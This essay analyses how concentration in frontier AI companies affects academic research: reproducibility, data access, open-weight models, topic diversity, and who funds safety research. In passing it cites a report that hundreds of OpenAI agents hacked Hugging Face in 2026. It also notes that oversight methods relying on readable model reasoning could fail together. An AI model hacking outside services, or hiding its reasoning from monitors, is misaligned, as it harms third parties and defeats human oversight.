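In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code and made the code fully open source for only four. In 2020, the two groups were about the same size. Stanford HAI also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, amount of training data or training duration for several of their largest models.

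Without details of a model's design, data and training, outsiders can't reproduce it or work out why it is better than the one before. Suppose a lab's new model scores 15 points higher in mathematics after the lab changed the design, doubled the data and trained it for longer. To find out which change mattered, somebody has to train several versions that each differ in one respect. The lab may already have done this, but an outsider would need both the details and the compute.

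Estimates can replace some of the missing information. Epoch AI estimates how much compute a company used to train a model from its hardware or, failing that, from the model's performance, but no comparable method can reconstruct the contents of the training data. Researchers can also use models whose training methods and data are fully published. Khandelwal and colleagues could plan to repeat Pythia's training because its creators had described it in enough detail. Such models are well suited to studying how networks learn in general, but researchers can't use them to find out what OpenAI or Google did differently.

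Besiroglu and colleagues tested whether companies share less than universities do by checking whether the code was public for 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced a new model. About 81% of purely academic teams had released their code, and the study's statistical model implies a rate of about 49% for teams entirely from industry. Because the sample is small, the industry rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Coakley and colleagues found fuller documentation in industry papers, which is consistent with this result if companies describe their methods well but keep their code private.

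Labs sometimes let selected outsiders see more than the public can, as Anthropic did for METR's assessment. But Anthropic cut material from the published version, so readers had to trust METR's judgement about evidence they couldn't see.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities should stop trying to compete with companies at the frontier. Instead, they should judge the quality of research and check where knowledge comes from and whether others can reproduce it. This would suit universities' strengths and save them a lot of money on chips. To do it for research on frontier models, though, they would need details that the labs keep private.

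### How people use the models

Only the company that runs a chatbot has a full record of its conversations with users. Without that record, outsiders can't measure how many people ask for medical advice, how often they get bad advice, or whether a new version has made things worse. Besiroglu and colleagues expect companies' own studies to concentrate on how a system behaves at scale with real users, which outsiders would find hardest to check.

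Companies have a good reason not to hand over their chat records, which contain people's private conversations. Researchers can instead run surveys, pay people to use a chatbot in a laboratory, or ask volunteers to donate their conversations. These methods work quite well for common behaviour but badly for rare behaviour, which may matter most for safety.

If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in one conversation in a million, a study of 10,000 donated conversations would have about a 1% chance of containing a single case. A company with a billion conversations would have about 1,000. Collecting more donations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because volunteers may leave out embarrassing conversations.

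Companies can publish totals without exposing anyone's messages, and for most purposes this is probably the best substitute for giving researchers the messages themselves. But the company chooses what to count, and nobody outside the company can check the count.

### Whether open-weight models make outsiders independent

The main objection to the third premise is that researchers don't need the frontier labs' models because open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are nearly as good. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index was eight points, comparable to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and it had widened slightly since October 2025.

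For much of science, using a model four months behind the best hardly matters. Someone studying how networks represent concepts, or why a training method works, can learn as much from the older model. Researchers already work this way. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most used in the papers they studied. Researchers also adopted BERT, an early language model that Google released in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 65 papers at NeurIPS in 2021, about 3% of the conference, that studied or experimented with BERT models.

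The lag matters more for research on particular systems. If Anthropic states that its newest model rarely deceives users, experiments on a Chinese open-weight model can't confirm or refute that claim, even if the two models have similar scores. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* sets a sensible standard by asking whether universities can test companies' claims and identify risks without depending on the companies they are evaluating. Open weights meet that standard for open models but not for closed ones, which include the models at the frontier.

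The largest open models are also hard to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone need at least 13 of them. The typical academic with four GPUs can't load the model. She could pay a cloud company to run it, but would then often be limited to sending text and receiving answers, as with a closed model. A model with 32 billion parameters, such as the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, fits on one H100.

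Companies pay to train most open models, and they could stop releasing them. Researchers would keep the models they had already downloaded, but if all releases stopped and the frontier kept advancing, a four-month lag behind it would grow to 16 months after a year. Non-profit developers such as the Allen Institute reduce this risk, provided that their donors keep funding them.

With open weights, researchers don't depend on a lab for day-to-day access to a model, which is enough for much academic research. But researchers still depend on companies for future models. Open weights don't necessarily come with training data or code, and they provide no record of how people use the models. Even the developer has no such record when people run a model on their own machines.

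### Research with unreleased models

Epoch AI's comparison can't cover models that no outsider can test, and some research now relies on such models. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) published a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model.

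The conjecture concerns when quantum computers can beat ordinary ones. Some quantum algorithms need exponentially fewer looks at their input because the input contains a hidden pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis believed no such saving was possible on yes-or-no questions about random input, which almost never has a pattern.

Earlier work had shown that if a quantum computer looks at its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. The conjecture states that if such a polynomial varies much, at least one bit must have a sizeable influence on it. An ordinary computer can look up that bit, find the next influential one, and continue until the remaining bits hardly matter. It can then estimate how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes. PSI's proof shows that in a polynomial of degree d, some bit has an influence of at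 least about 1/d⁶. For most inputs, the ordinary computer therefore needs at most a fixed power of T looks, rather than exponentially many.

Anyone can check PSI's proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, because PSI published it with code for Lean, a program that verifies every step. How the proof was found is much harder to study. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that he doesn't know how much PSI's system contributed and how much came from the Anthropic model. The obvious test would be to run PSI's system with a public model, and then run the Anthropic model without PSI's system. Only people with access to both the system and the model can do the whole test.

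The case doesn't show that an unreleased model was necessary, because a public one might also have found the proof. PSI is a separate company from Anthropic, so outsiders do sometimes get access to unreleased models. But they get it by private arrangement, and another mathematician can't buy the same access.

If labs release such models within a few months, outsiders will then be able to do the same work. That helps people who want to use the methods, but is much less help to those who hoped to solve the problem first. A three-month lead is about 30 times as long as PSI's system needed for its proof. Aaronson mentions experts and graduate students who had built their whole research programmes around this conjecture. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August 2026 had written an exposition of PSI's proof by November.

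## Whether company influence narrows the questions researchers study

AI researchers have probably become more concentrated on a few topics over the past decade, but nobody has shown how much companies contributed to this. The fourth premise, that concentration and dependence narrow what the field studies, holds only if the field has narrowed and companies helped cause it. A company could narrow research just by hiring and funding people who work on what it needs. But researchers may also crowd into one area because somebody has found a method that works.

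The diversity of a field's research depends on how many questions and methods it pursues, how evenly researchers spread their effort over them, and how much those questions and methods differ from each other.

### Scoring the diversity of a field

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022), which first circulated in 2020, is the best-known attempt to measure this for AI. The researchers started with the 1.84 million papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a website for papers that have not yet gone through peer review. They took about 89,000 papers from the site's four main AI categories, listed the technical terms that were unusually common in them, and searched the rest of the site for papers that used those terms heavily. A medical paper that relied on AI could therefore count as AI research.

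To find the topics, Klinger and his colleagues then used an algorithm that linked words appearing in the same abstracts and split the resulting network into 750 clusters. One cluster contained "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare", for example, and another contained "ads", "click" and "revenue". They dropped 193 clusters, mostly collections of words that turn up in any academic paper, and treated the rest as topics. A paper could cover several topics.

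Finally, they scored how spread out the topics were. Suppose a field has only three topics: language, vision and logic. Language and vision often appear in the same papers, so the distance between them is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Logic rarely appears with either, so its distance from each is 0.9.

| | Even field | Logic shrinks | Logic disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of language, vision and logic | 30%, 30%, 40% | 50%, 40%, 10% | 55%, 45%, 0% |
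| Balance | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Rao-Stirling | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Weitzman | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Balance depends only on the shares. One version is the chance that two randomly chosen papers are on different topics. For the even field, this is 1 − (0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.66. The Rao-Stirling score multiplies together the two shares in each pair of topics and the distance between the topics, then adds up the results. It falls by almost half when logic shrinks, because the field has lost most of its work on the topic least like the others. The Weitzman score joins the topics into a family tree, most similar first, and adds up the distances at the joins (here 0.2 + 0.9). It ignores the shares, so a topic counts in full as long as anybody works on it.

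Klinger and colleagues calculated each score in three ways. Balance and Rao-Stirling rose strongly after 2012, as researchers applied deep learning to new problems, and stopped rising in about 2017. The Weitzman score changed more smoothly and mostly levelled off earlier. The general pattern held with a different topic algorithm, with a different definition of AI and with equal numbers of papers per year, though in some versions diversity declined at the end. The main finding was therefore that diversity had stopped growing, which is a weaker claim than "narrowing" suggests.

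Company research seemed to cover a narrower range of topics than other research. The team drew 30 random samples of 1,000 papers with a company author, and 30 samples of papers without one, all from after 2015. On average, the company samples scored lower on every version of every measure. Companies did relatively more work on advertising, recommendations and GPU efficiency, and less on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics.

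The difference is less certain for individual organisations. A regression on 188 organisations controlled for how many papers each had published. Companies scored lower in eight of its nine basic versions, but only two of those results were statistically significant at the 5% level. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were also narrow, ranking near Google and Microsoft, although with wide margins of error. These universities are among those that write the most papers with companies. Working with companies may have narrowed their research, or companies may seek out departments that already specialise in deep learning.

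Companies accounted for less than a fifth of participation in AI papers, so their own papers can't have narrowed the field much unless other researchers followed them. Papers with a company author averaged 26.5 citations, compared with 13.6 for other papers, and part of that gap remained after allowing for topic. But these citations don't necessarily mean that the researchers citing company papers changed what they study.

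### Later checks

Later studies agree more about companies than about the field as a whole. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals into 150 topics and measured how unevenly the papers were spread across them. The spread became more even until around 2012, then less even. They call this consistent with the earlier finding, but the timing conflicts, because in Klinger's data diversity grew strongly just after 2012. The two studies' different selections of papers may explain the conflict. Of the AI papers in Klinger's data, 94% date from after 2012, so some of the early growth could come from new groups of researchers starting to use the website.

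Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the words in pairs of papers from the same year. Computer science papers became steadily more alike between 2015 and 2025, while mathematics and physics papers hardly changed. The trend began well before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2021. The team concluded from the most common terms that computer scientists were gathering around deep learning and generative AI. Formatting may account for some of the change. In biomedicine, much of an apparent rise in similarity disappeared when the team removed standard phrases about licences and authors' roles. The team reports no such correction for computer science.

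Neither study separates companies from universities. Houssard compared the two using samples of equal size and found that academic papers covered more topics in all four branches of AI he examined. Papers with a company author also combined topics in more conventional ways. Company code, however, was more varied. About 41% of academic code collections were written only in Python, compared with 36% of those from industry. In information retrieval, the science behind search engines, *Understanding Teams and Productivity in Information Retrieval Research (2000-2018)* (2024) also found that academic topics were more varied, while companies concentrated on particular platforms and commercial uses.

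*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) measured a paper's novelty by how unusual its combination of citations was. In 2020, the median score for university teams was 2.8 times that for company teams. University teams still scored higher after the researchers adjusted for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige. Mixed teams scored lower than university teams on novelty, though they gained in citations. This is fairly good evidence that university and company teams do different work. However, an unusual combination of citations is only a rough sign of a new idea, and companies produced 25 of the 27 record-setting models that the researchers counted for 2022.

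### Papers that companies pay for

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* examines funding instead of employment. It groups 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences between 2018 and 2022 by the funders named in their acknowledgements.

| | Company funding | Public or non-profit funding | No funder identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
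| Mean citations | 304 | 171 | 49 |
| References to the ten fields that company-funded papers cite most | 77% | 75% | 72% |
| Average age of the papers they cite | 4.8 years | 4.9 years | 5.0–5.1 years |

The gap in citations is large, but funding explains less than 2% of the variation in citations between papers, based on the square of the 0.133 correlation. The paper incorrectly reports 13.3%, which is the correlation without squaring.

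The paper also reports that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. Company-funded papers had an h5-index of 570, which means that 570 of them had at least 570 citations each. The group with public or non-profit funding was larger and had an index of 893, so a paper in that group needed at least 893 citations to count as high-impact. The medians are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on these different thresholds.

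The other differences are small. Company-funded papers cited each other two percentage points more than the average for all three groups. Both other groups favoured papers from their own group more strongly, so the "greater insularity" in the paper's title is misleading. Liang's team grouped papers by employer rather than funding, and found that company teams did favour papers from their own group more than university teams did. Company-funded papers also cited work about seven weeks newer, on average, than publicly or non-profit-funded papers did. In a sample this large, such a gap can be statistically significant and still make almost no difference to what researchers study.

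The citations also don't show what the money achieved. Companies may fund researchers who would have been cited anyway. They also pay for widely used tools such as PyTorch, whose users may cite the paper that introduced it.

### Grants, jobs, tools and data

Company funding can shift which questions a field studies even if no researcher changes their mind. Suppose 50 researchers study how a social media platform's design affects people, another 50 study how users behave, and each writes two papers a year. If a company gives 20 of the second group enough money to double their output, the share of papers about user behavior rises from half to 58% (140 of 240). Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues call this "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). In their example from medicine, drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to make certain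 heart drugs look safe and effective, and those scientists often became prominent as a result.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, looked for such a pattern in 295 papers from leading journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. These ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. The team could not tell whether companies had changed researchers' priorities or picked researchers who already shared the companies' priorities. The 49% figure is also a loose measure of influence, because one author with a tie was enough to count a whole paper, and only 21% of the authors had one.

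Company grants look less important in AI, where about 10% of the conference papers from 2018 to 2022 named a company funder and 51% named a public or non-profit one. But acknowledgements can leave out much of the funding that researchers receive from companies. When Bak-Coleman and West's team checked the CVs of journal editors, only 14% of the editors' years of company funding appeared in public records.

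Hiring affects research differently, because it takes people out of public research. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) studied about 60,700 AI researchers. Some 8% had moved from universities to companies, and they had the most publications and citations. Akcigit and colleagues found that such researchers publish far less after they move. Their departure narrows public research only if they worked on different topics from the people who stayed, which no one has measured. Students may also choose topics that will get them hired, which would narrow university research before anyone left.

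Researchers may follow companies because shared tools and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) make it convenient, even if no company wants to steer science. A student can build a neural network in an afternoon with PyTorch, but she may have to write the software herself for a very different kind of system. If the benchmarks also suit neural networks, her system will look worse than it is. Klinger and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which an approach succeeds partly because the available chips, software and data happen to suit it. Deep learning took over when GPUs became good enough, and its success then funded chips and software that suited it even better.

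Companies have the most direct control over what researchers study when they own the data needed to study a product. Most social media companies gave academics extensive access to data in the mid-2010s and later restricted it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* reports that X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. The data available to outsiders showed mainly what users did and very little of what the platforms' algorithms had shown them, so researchers studied users more than platform design.

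The data can also be late or wrong. Academics in one project with Meta waited almost two years for a dataset. After several papers based on it had appeared, they discovered that it lacked nearly half the users with identified political preferences. For a later project on the 2020 US election, Meta approved all the experimental designs. It also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study, and did not tell readers of the first papers about them.

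Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team chose these examples to show how influence works and did not measure how common it is. They also acknowledge that collaboration gives academics data they could not get otherwise. The argument applies well to research on how chatbots affect their users, because only the companies have full records of the conversations. It doesn't apply to learning theory, and it applies much less to experiments on open-weight models.

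### When one method works

Fields can also narrow without company influence. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracked the topics of 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" in their keywords. By 2025 the number was 3,720, nearly a fifth of that year's papers. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

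The work that set off the rush into diffusion models came from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2020, as AlexNet had from the University of Toronto. In both cases, other researchers had an obvious reason to follow, because the method worked.

Some older topics shrank because the new method could handle the same tasks. At ACL, a leading conference on language, the number of machine translation papers peaked at 64 in 2019. Researchers once built separate systems to translate, correct grammar and work out what a pronoun refers to, and can now use one model for all three. A count of topics may show this as lost diversity even if nobody has abandoned a question worth asking. New topics also developed within the popular one. Papers on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the exact procedures a network has learned, rose from 13 in 2023 to 100 in 2025. An older topic's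 share of papers can also fall while its number of papers rises, because the five conferences published about eight times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017.

The timing gives this explanation some support. Coakley and colleagues found that industry's share of conference papers peaked between 2018 and 2021. Language models came to dominate the conferences after that. If companies were narrowing the field mainly through their own papers, the concentration should have eased after their share peaked. Companies could still have caused it indirectly. ChatGPT was a company's product, and language models work as well as they do partly because companies spent billions of dollars on them. This makes it hard to separate the method's success from the companies' influence.

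Too many researchers can also choose the same successful method when no company is involved. Klinger and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which each researcher has good reason to work on the leading technology, because most of the benefit of working on an alternative would go to others. Society would be better off in this model if some researchers kept working on the alternative anyway. If scientific success explains the narrowing, companies are less to blame for it, but public money for unfashionable research could still be worthwhile.

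### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful test would track individual researchers for several years before and after they took a company grant, began writing papers with company employees or joined a company. It would compare each of them with a researcher who had worked on the same topics at a similar university but had no such tie. If only the researchers with ties turned towards the company's topics, the ties probably caused the change. If both groups turned at the same rate, the success of the method would be the better explanation. If the researchers with ties were already working on the company's topics before the ties began, the company had selected them.

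Matching can't rule out that researchers apply for a company grant because they have already decided to change topic. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would help, because the two groups should closely resemble each other. A lasting difference between their topics would then probably come from the money.

Researchers could also compare problems where the same method works about equally well but profits differ widely. If researchers adopt methods only because they work, deep learning should spread as quickly to diagnosing rare diseases as to choosing advertisements, provided both groups of researchers have enough data and compute.

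### What researchers gain from working on the same thing

Some convergence is good for science. When thousands of people use the same software and similar models, a student can download a new method and test it the same day, and if she finds a mistake, her correction helps everyone. If researchers were split evenly among ten incompatible approaches, each would have only a tenth of the people to check it. Ideas also spread more easily between subfields. Khanbayov and Kurban found that methods from language models spread into computer vision, where models that combine images and text became one of the leading topics.

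The drawback is that everybody's systems share the same weaknesses. A field can reduce that risk with fairly little effort, because it doesn't need to divide its work evenly to keep alternatives alive. Backpropagation, the procedure researchers use to train nearly all of today's neural networks, had few practical results for decades, but enough people kept working on it for others to pick it up when computers became fast enough. State space models, an alternative to the transformer, were the topic of 42 papers at the five conferences in 2025, up from three in 2023. Those papers are only 0.2% of the total and barely affect a balance score, but they could give researchers somewhere to start if transformers stop improving.

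## Who does and pays for safety research

Frontier labs publish the most-cited research on AI safety, while a few donors and governments pay for much of the work done elsewhere. Several of the largest donors have also invested in the labs. Companies could therefore narrow safety research both by employing the people who do it and by being the source of funding for outside research.

Besides interpretability, safety research includes alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and evaluation, which tests what a system can do and how it behaves.

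### What companies and universities publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). They searched OpenAlex, a free database of research papers, for titles and abstracts from January 2020 to March 2025 that contained terms such as "language model" or "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They then used one of OpenAI's language models to help pick out the papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories.

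Of the 9,439 papers, 1,178 counted as safety research, with 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. The broad definition covered any work that makes a model safer or more reliable, before or after release, so a paper on reducing coding errors could count.

Strauss and colleagues split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half a paper and half the citations. The six universities produced 3,578 papers on all generative AI topics and the companies 1,527, but the average company paper had 78 citations, compared with 22 for the average university paper. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. Safety papers made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'.

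The companies' most influential safety papers were about alignment and testing models, mostly before release. Universities had far more influence in research on ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats job applicants differently according to race or gender. Strauss and colleagues were most concerned about what happens after release. They searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to eight areas they consider risky, and found them in 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers.

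The differences between areas are larger than that two-point gap. The table gives the number of papers on each area, with the rate per 1,000 generative AI papers in brackets.

| Area | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (15) | 9 (6) |
| Misinformation | 53 (15) | 8 (5) |
| Finance | 36 (10) | 9 (6) |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 28 (8) | 24 (16) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addictive design and reward hacking | 16 (4) | 6 (4) |
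| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 (4) | 5 (3) |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 (4) | 7 (5) |
| Copyright | 3 (1) | 2 (1) |

Relative to their output, companies wrote less than half as much as universities about medicine and misinformation and about 60% as much about finance, but twice as much about accuracy. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a fact or writes broken code, so companies have a commercial reason to study those errors. This fits the claim that companies choose safety topics partly by what helps their products. However, some counts are as low as eight or nine papers, so a few more would change these comparisons.

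In the last four areas in the table, companies and universities published about equally little. Strauss and colleagues found only 22 papers on persuasion and related behaviour in more than five years, and none dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Company priorities can't fully explain this gap, since it is about as wide at universities.

Part of the explanation may be that such research needs human subjects. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them academics, and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studies of real people produce valuable evidence, but they lacked time, money and participants. Technical researchers tended to value such studies less and to work less with other disciplines. The survey reached people mainly through one conference, and those who agreed to an interview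 were probably already interested in the subject. Still, a university could remove several of these obstacles without help from an AI lab.

Strauss and colleagues also attribute the companies' focus to a philosophy that puts unlikely future catastrophes ahead of present harms. Their data end in March 2025, and those catastrophes now look less remote. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in 2026. Research on controlling autonomous systems now addresses a present problem too. Nine company papers on medicine are still too few, since people also ask chatbots for medical advice.

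### What a count of papers misses

These figures can't show how concentrated safety research is overall, because Strauss and colleagues chose only eleven prominent institutions. Their sample excludes Chinese labs, government institutes and independent non-profits such as METR. By a keyword count, researchers posted about 3,800 papers on AI safety to arXiv in 2025 alone, up from about 350 in 2021. The eleven institutions probably wrote fewer than half of them.

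Citation totals can also depend on a single paper. The data lack the main version of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. That version had about 13,000 citations, which would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters. Strauss and colleagues also didn't collect papers from Meta's website. Both gaps make the companies look less influential than they are.

The most serious problem with counting papers is that a lab can do safety work without publishing it. Only four papers in the sample covered moderation and filtering, although companies filter their chatbots' output every day. The count also excludes system cards, in which labs describe how they tested a new model. So although the count is good evidence that companies publish little about safeguards on released models, it is poor evidence that they do little work on them. Strauss and colleagues also saw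 signs of a general decline in publication between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind.

Unpublished safety work can benefit the public by making a company's products safer. But other developers can't copy a safeguard they haven't read about, and outsiders can't check whether it works.

### Who pays for work outside the labs

Labs pay for their own safety teams, but their published accounts don't separate safety from other research. Their promises aren't a reliable guide to safety spending either. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and promised it 20% of the company's compute over four years, but disbanded the team in May 2024.

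Funding from outside the labs is easier to trace. Named grants for AI safety between 2005 and June 2026 total about $764 million, a little less than OpenAI spent on research computing every five weeks in 2025. Three sources provided 63% of it. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave $177 million, the British government's AI safety institute and its programmes accounted for about $159 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $144 million. Open Philanthropy's true total is higher, because its yearly totals for safety up to 2024 add up to about $305 million.

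Philanthropists such as Cari Tuna, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn paid for nearly all safety research outside the AI companies until about 2023, when several governments set up institutes of their own. Tuna and her husband Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

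Donations are now growing quickly. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had directed $89 million to reducing AI risk by the end of 2025. By June 2026 its total was $266 million, two-thirds of it directed in the previous six months. Coefficient Giving was on course to more than double its 2025 giving to AI safety.

Donors have divided this money unevenly among the branches of safety research. Evaluation received about $97 million in named grants, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025 and most of it from governments. Interpretability received only about $1 million, yet the number of papers on its main branch rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. General grants or university budgets must have supported some of that research. Companies probably paid for much of the rest, since they want to know why their models misbehave, and investors put $50 million into one interpretability start-up,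 Goodfire. Outside money seems to have gone where companies have less reason to pay, which is a sensible aim for donors.

A few large donors can narrow research just as a few large labs can. Labs decide what their employees study, what they publish and what outsiders may see, while donors decide which independent groups have the money to operate. If one foundation funded every outside group, its mistakes would affect all of them, even if the industry had a hundred labs.

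Depending on one donor is risky even when the donor has good judgement. The FTX Future Fund, funded by a cryptocurrency exchange, made $18.7 million in named grants to AI safety between February and August 2022. When the exchange collapsed that November, the grants stopped and some recipients had to return money.

### Donors with a stake in the labs

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI's commercial business. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI's equity and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). These holdings make it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report cited in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or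 about $1 for every $4,000 it held.

The OpenAI Foundation has said it will give at least $1 billion in 2026, but only part of that will pay for safety research. Its website lists "AI resilience" as one of three initial priorities, alongside work such as curing diseases. In October it announced $50 million for 163 community groups, including arts organisations and local newsrooms (*Supporting Communities*, 2026).

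If the OpenAI Foundation paid a university group to test chatbots, and the group found a serious flaw in ChatGPT, the news could lower OpenAI's value. A 1% drop would cost the foundation about $1.7 billion, roughly 40 times what it gave away in 2025. The foundation therefore has a strong incentive to prefer research that can't embarrass OpenAI, though this doesn't show that it has ever acted on that incentive. Because it controls the company, the foundation could also make OpenAI fix the flaw, which other donors could not do.

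Several other large donors have had a stake in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested.

| Donor | Source of its money | Recent giving | Link to a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | On course to more than double in 2026 | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic |
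| Longview Philanthropy | The donors it advises | $177 million in the first half of 2026 | Depends on the donor |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $41 million in 2025, for all causes | Controls OpenAI |
| Macroscopic, formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research | Its own funds, some of which it invests | Up to $100 million planned for 2026 | Invested in Anthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn | $20–40 million planned for 2026 | Tallinn invested in Anthropic |
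| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million for a safety science programme | Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic |

An investment in 2021 doesn't show what any of these donors owns today, and some of them cared about AI safety long before Anthropic existed. They may have invested because they hoped the company would be safer than its rivals. But a group that wants to criticise Anthropic would have trouble finding a large private donor with no past or present tie to a frontier lab.

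Having several funders doesn't necessarily solve this problem. FAR.AI, an independent safety institute, announced more than $30 million from five main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and described this variety as a way to stay independent. The five are Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown's CSET, and a fund that the labs' industry association supports. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, helped found CSET with $55 million. FAR.AI is still safer with five funders than with one, because it could survive losing any one of them, but all five have some connection to the labs or to Coefficient Giving.

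New donations for safety research may also be tied to the AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the next wave at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. That would be more than four times the National Science Foundation's whole budget. The forecast could easily be wrong, since it depends on share prices and on whether newly rich people give as much as expected. If the money does arrive, safety researchers could have many more donors to ask, but those donors' wealth would depend on the same few companies.

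### Approaches that fail together

Funders don't know which approach to AI safety will work, so it makes sense to back several, provided that the approaches won't all fail for the same reason.

Suppose five research programmes each have a 50% chance of failing. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all five fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But suppose there is also a 50% chance that the five share one fate, because each relies on an assumption that will turn out true or false for all of them. In general, if each of k approaches fails with probability q, and with probability c they share one fate, all of them fail with probability

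cq + (1 − c)qᵏ.

The first part covers cases where they succeed or fail together, and the second covers those where they fail separately. With q = 0.5, k = 5 and c = 0.5, the result is 0.25 + 0.016, or about 27%.

| Chance of a shared fate (c) | All of 5 approaches fail | All of 10 approaches fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

This example is only illustrative, because nobody knows the true values of q and c for safety research, but it shows that making approaches more independent can help more than adding new ones. With five approaches and c = 0.5, doubling the number of approaches lowers the chance of total failure by less than two percentage points, while halving c lowers it by about 12.

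Funding several approaches leaves less money for each. Suppose that dividing the budget five ways raises each approach's chance of failing from 50% to 80%. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all five fail is 33%, still lower than the 50% chance of failure from funding only one. But if there is a 50% chance that their outcomes are tied together, so that all succeed or all fail, the chance that all five fail rises to 56%. Spreading money thinly over approaches that share an assumption can therefore be riskier than funding one approach well.

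Several ways of catching misbehaviour assume that models will keep writing out their reasoning in words people can read. If future models reasoned in some other form, all of those methods could fail at once, however many teams had worked on them. Approaches can also fail together because they rely on the same donor, or because they work only if labs choose to use them. Adding another team at a different lab gives little protection against either problem.

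### Working inside a lab

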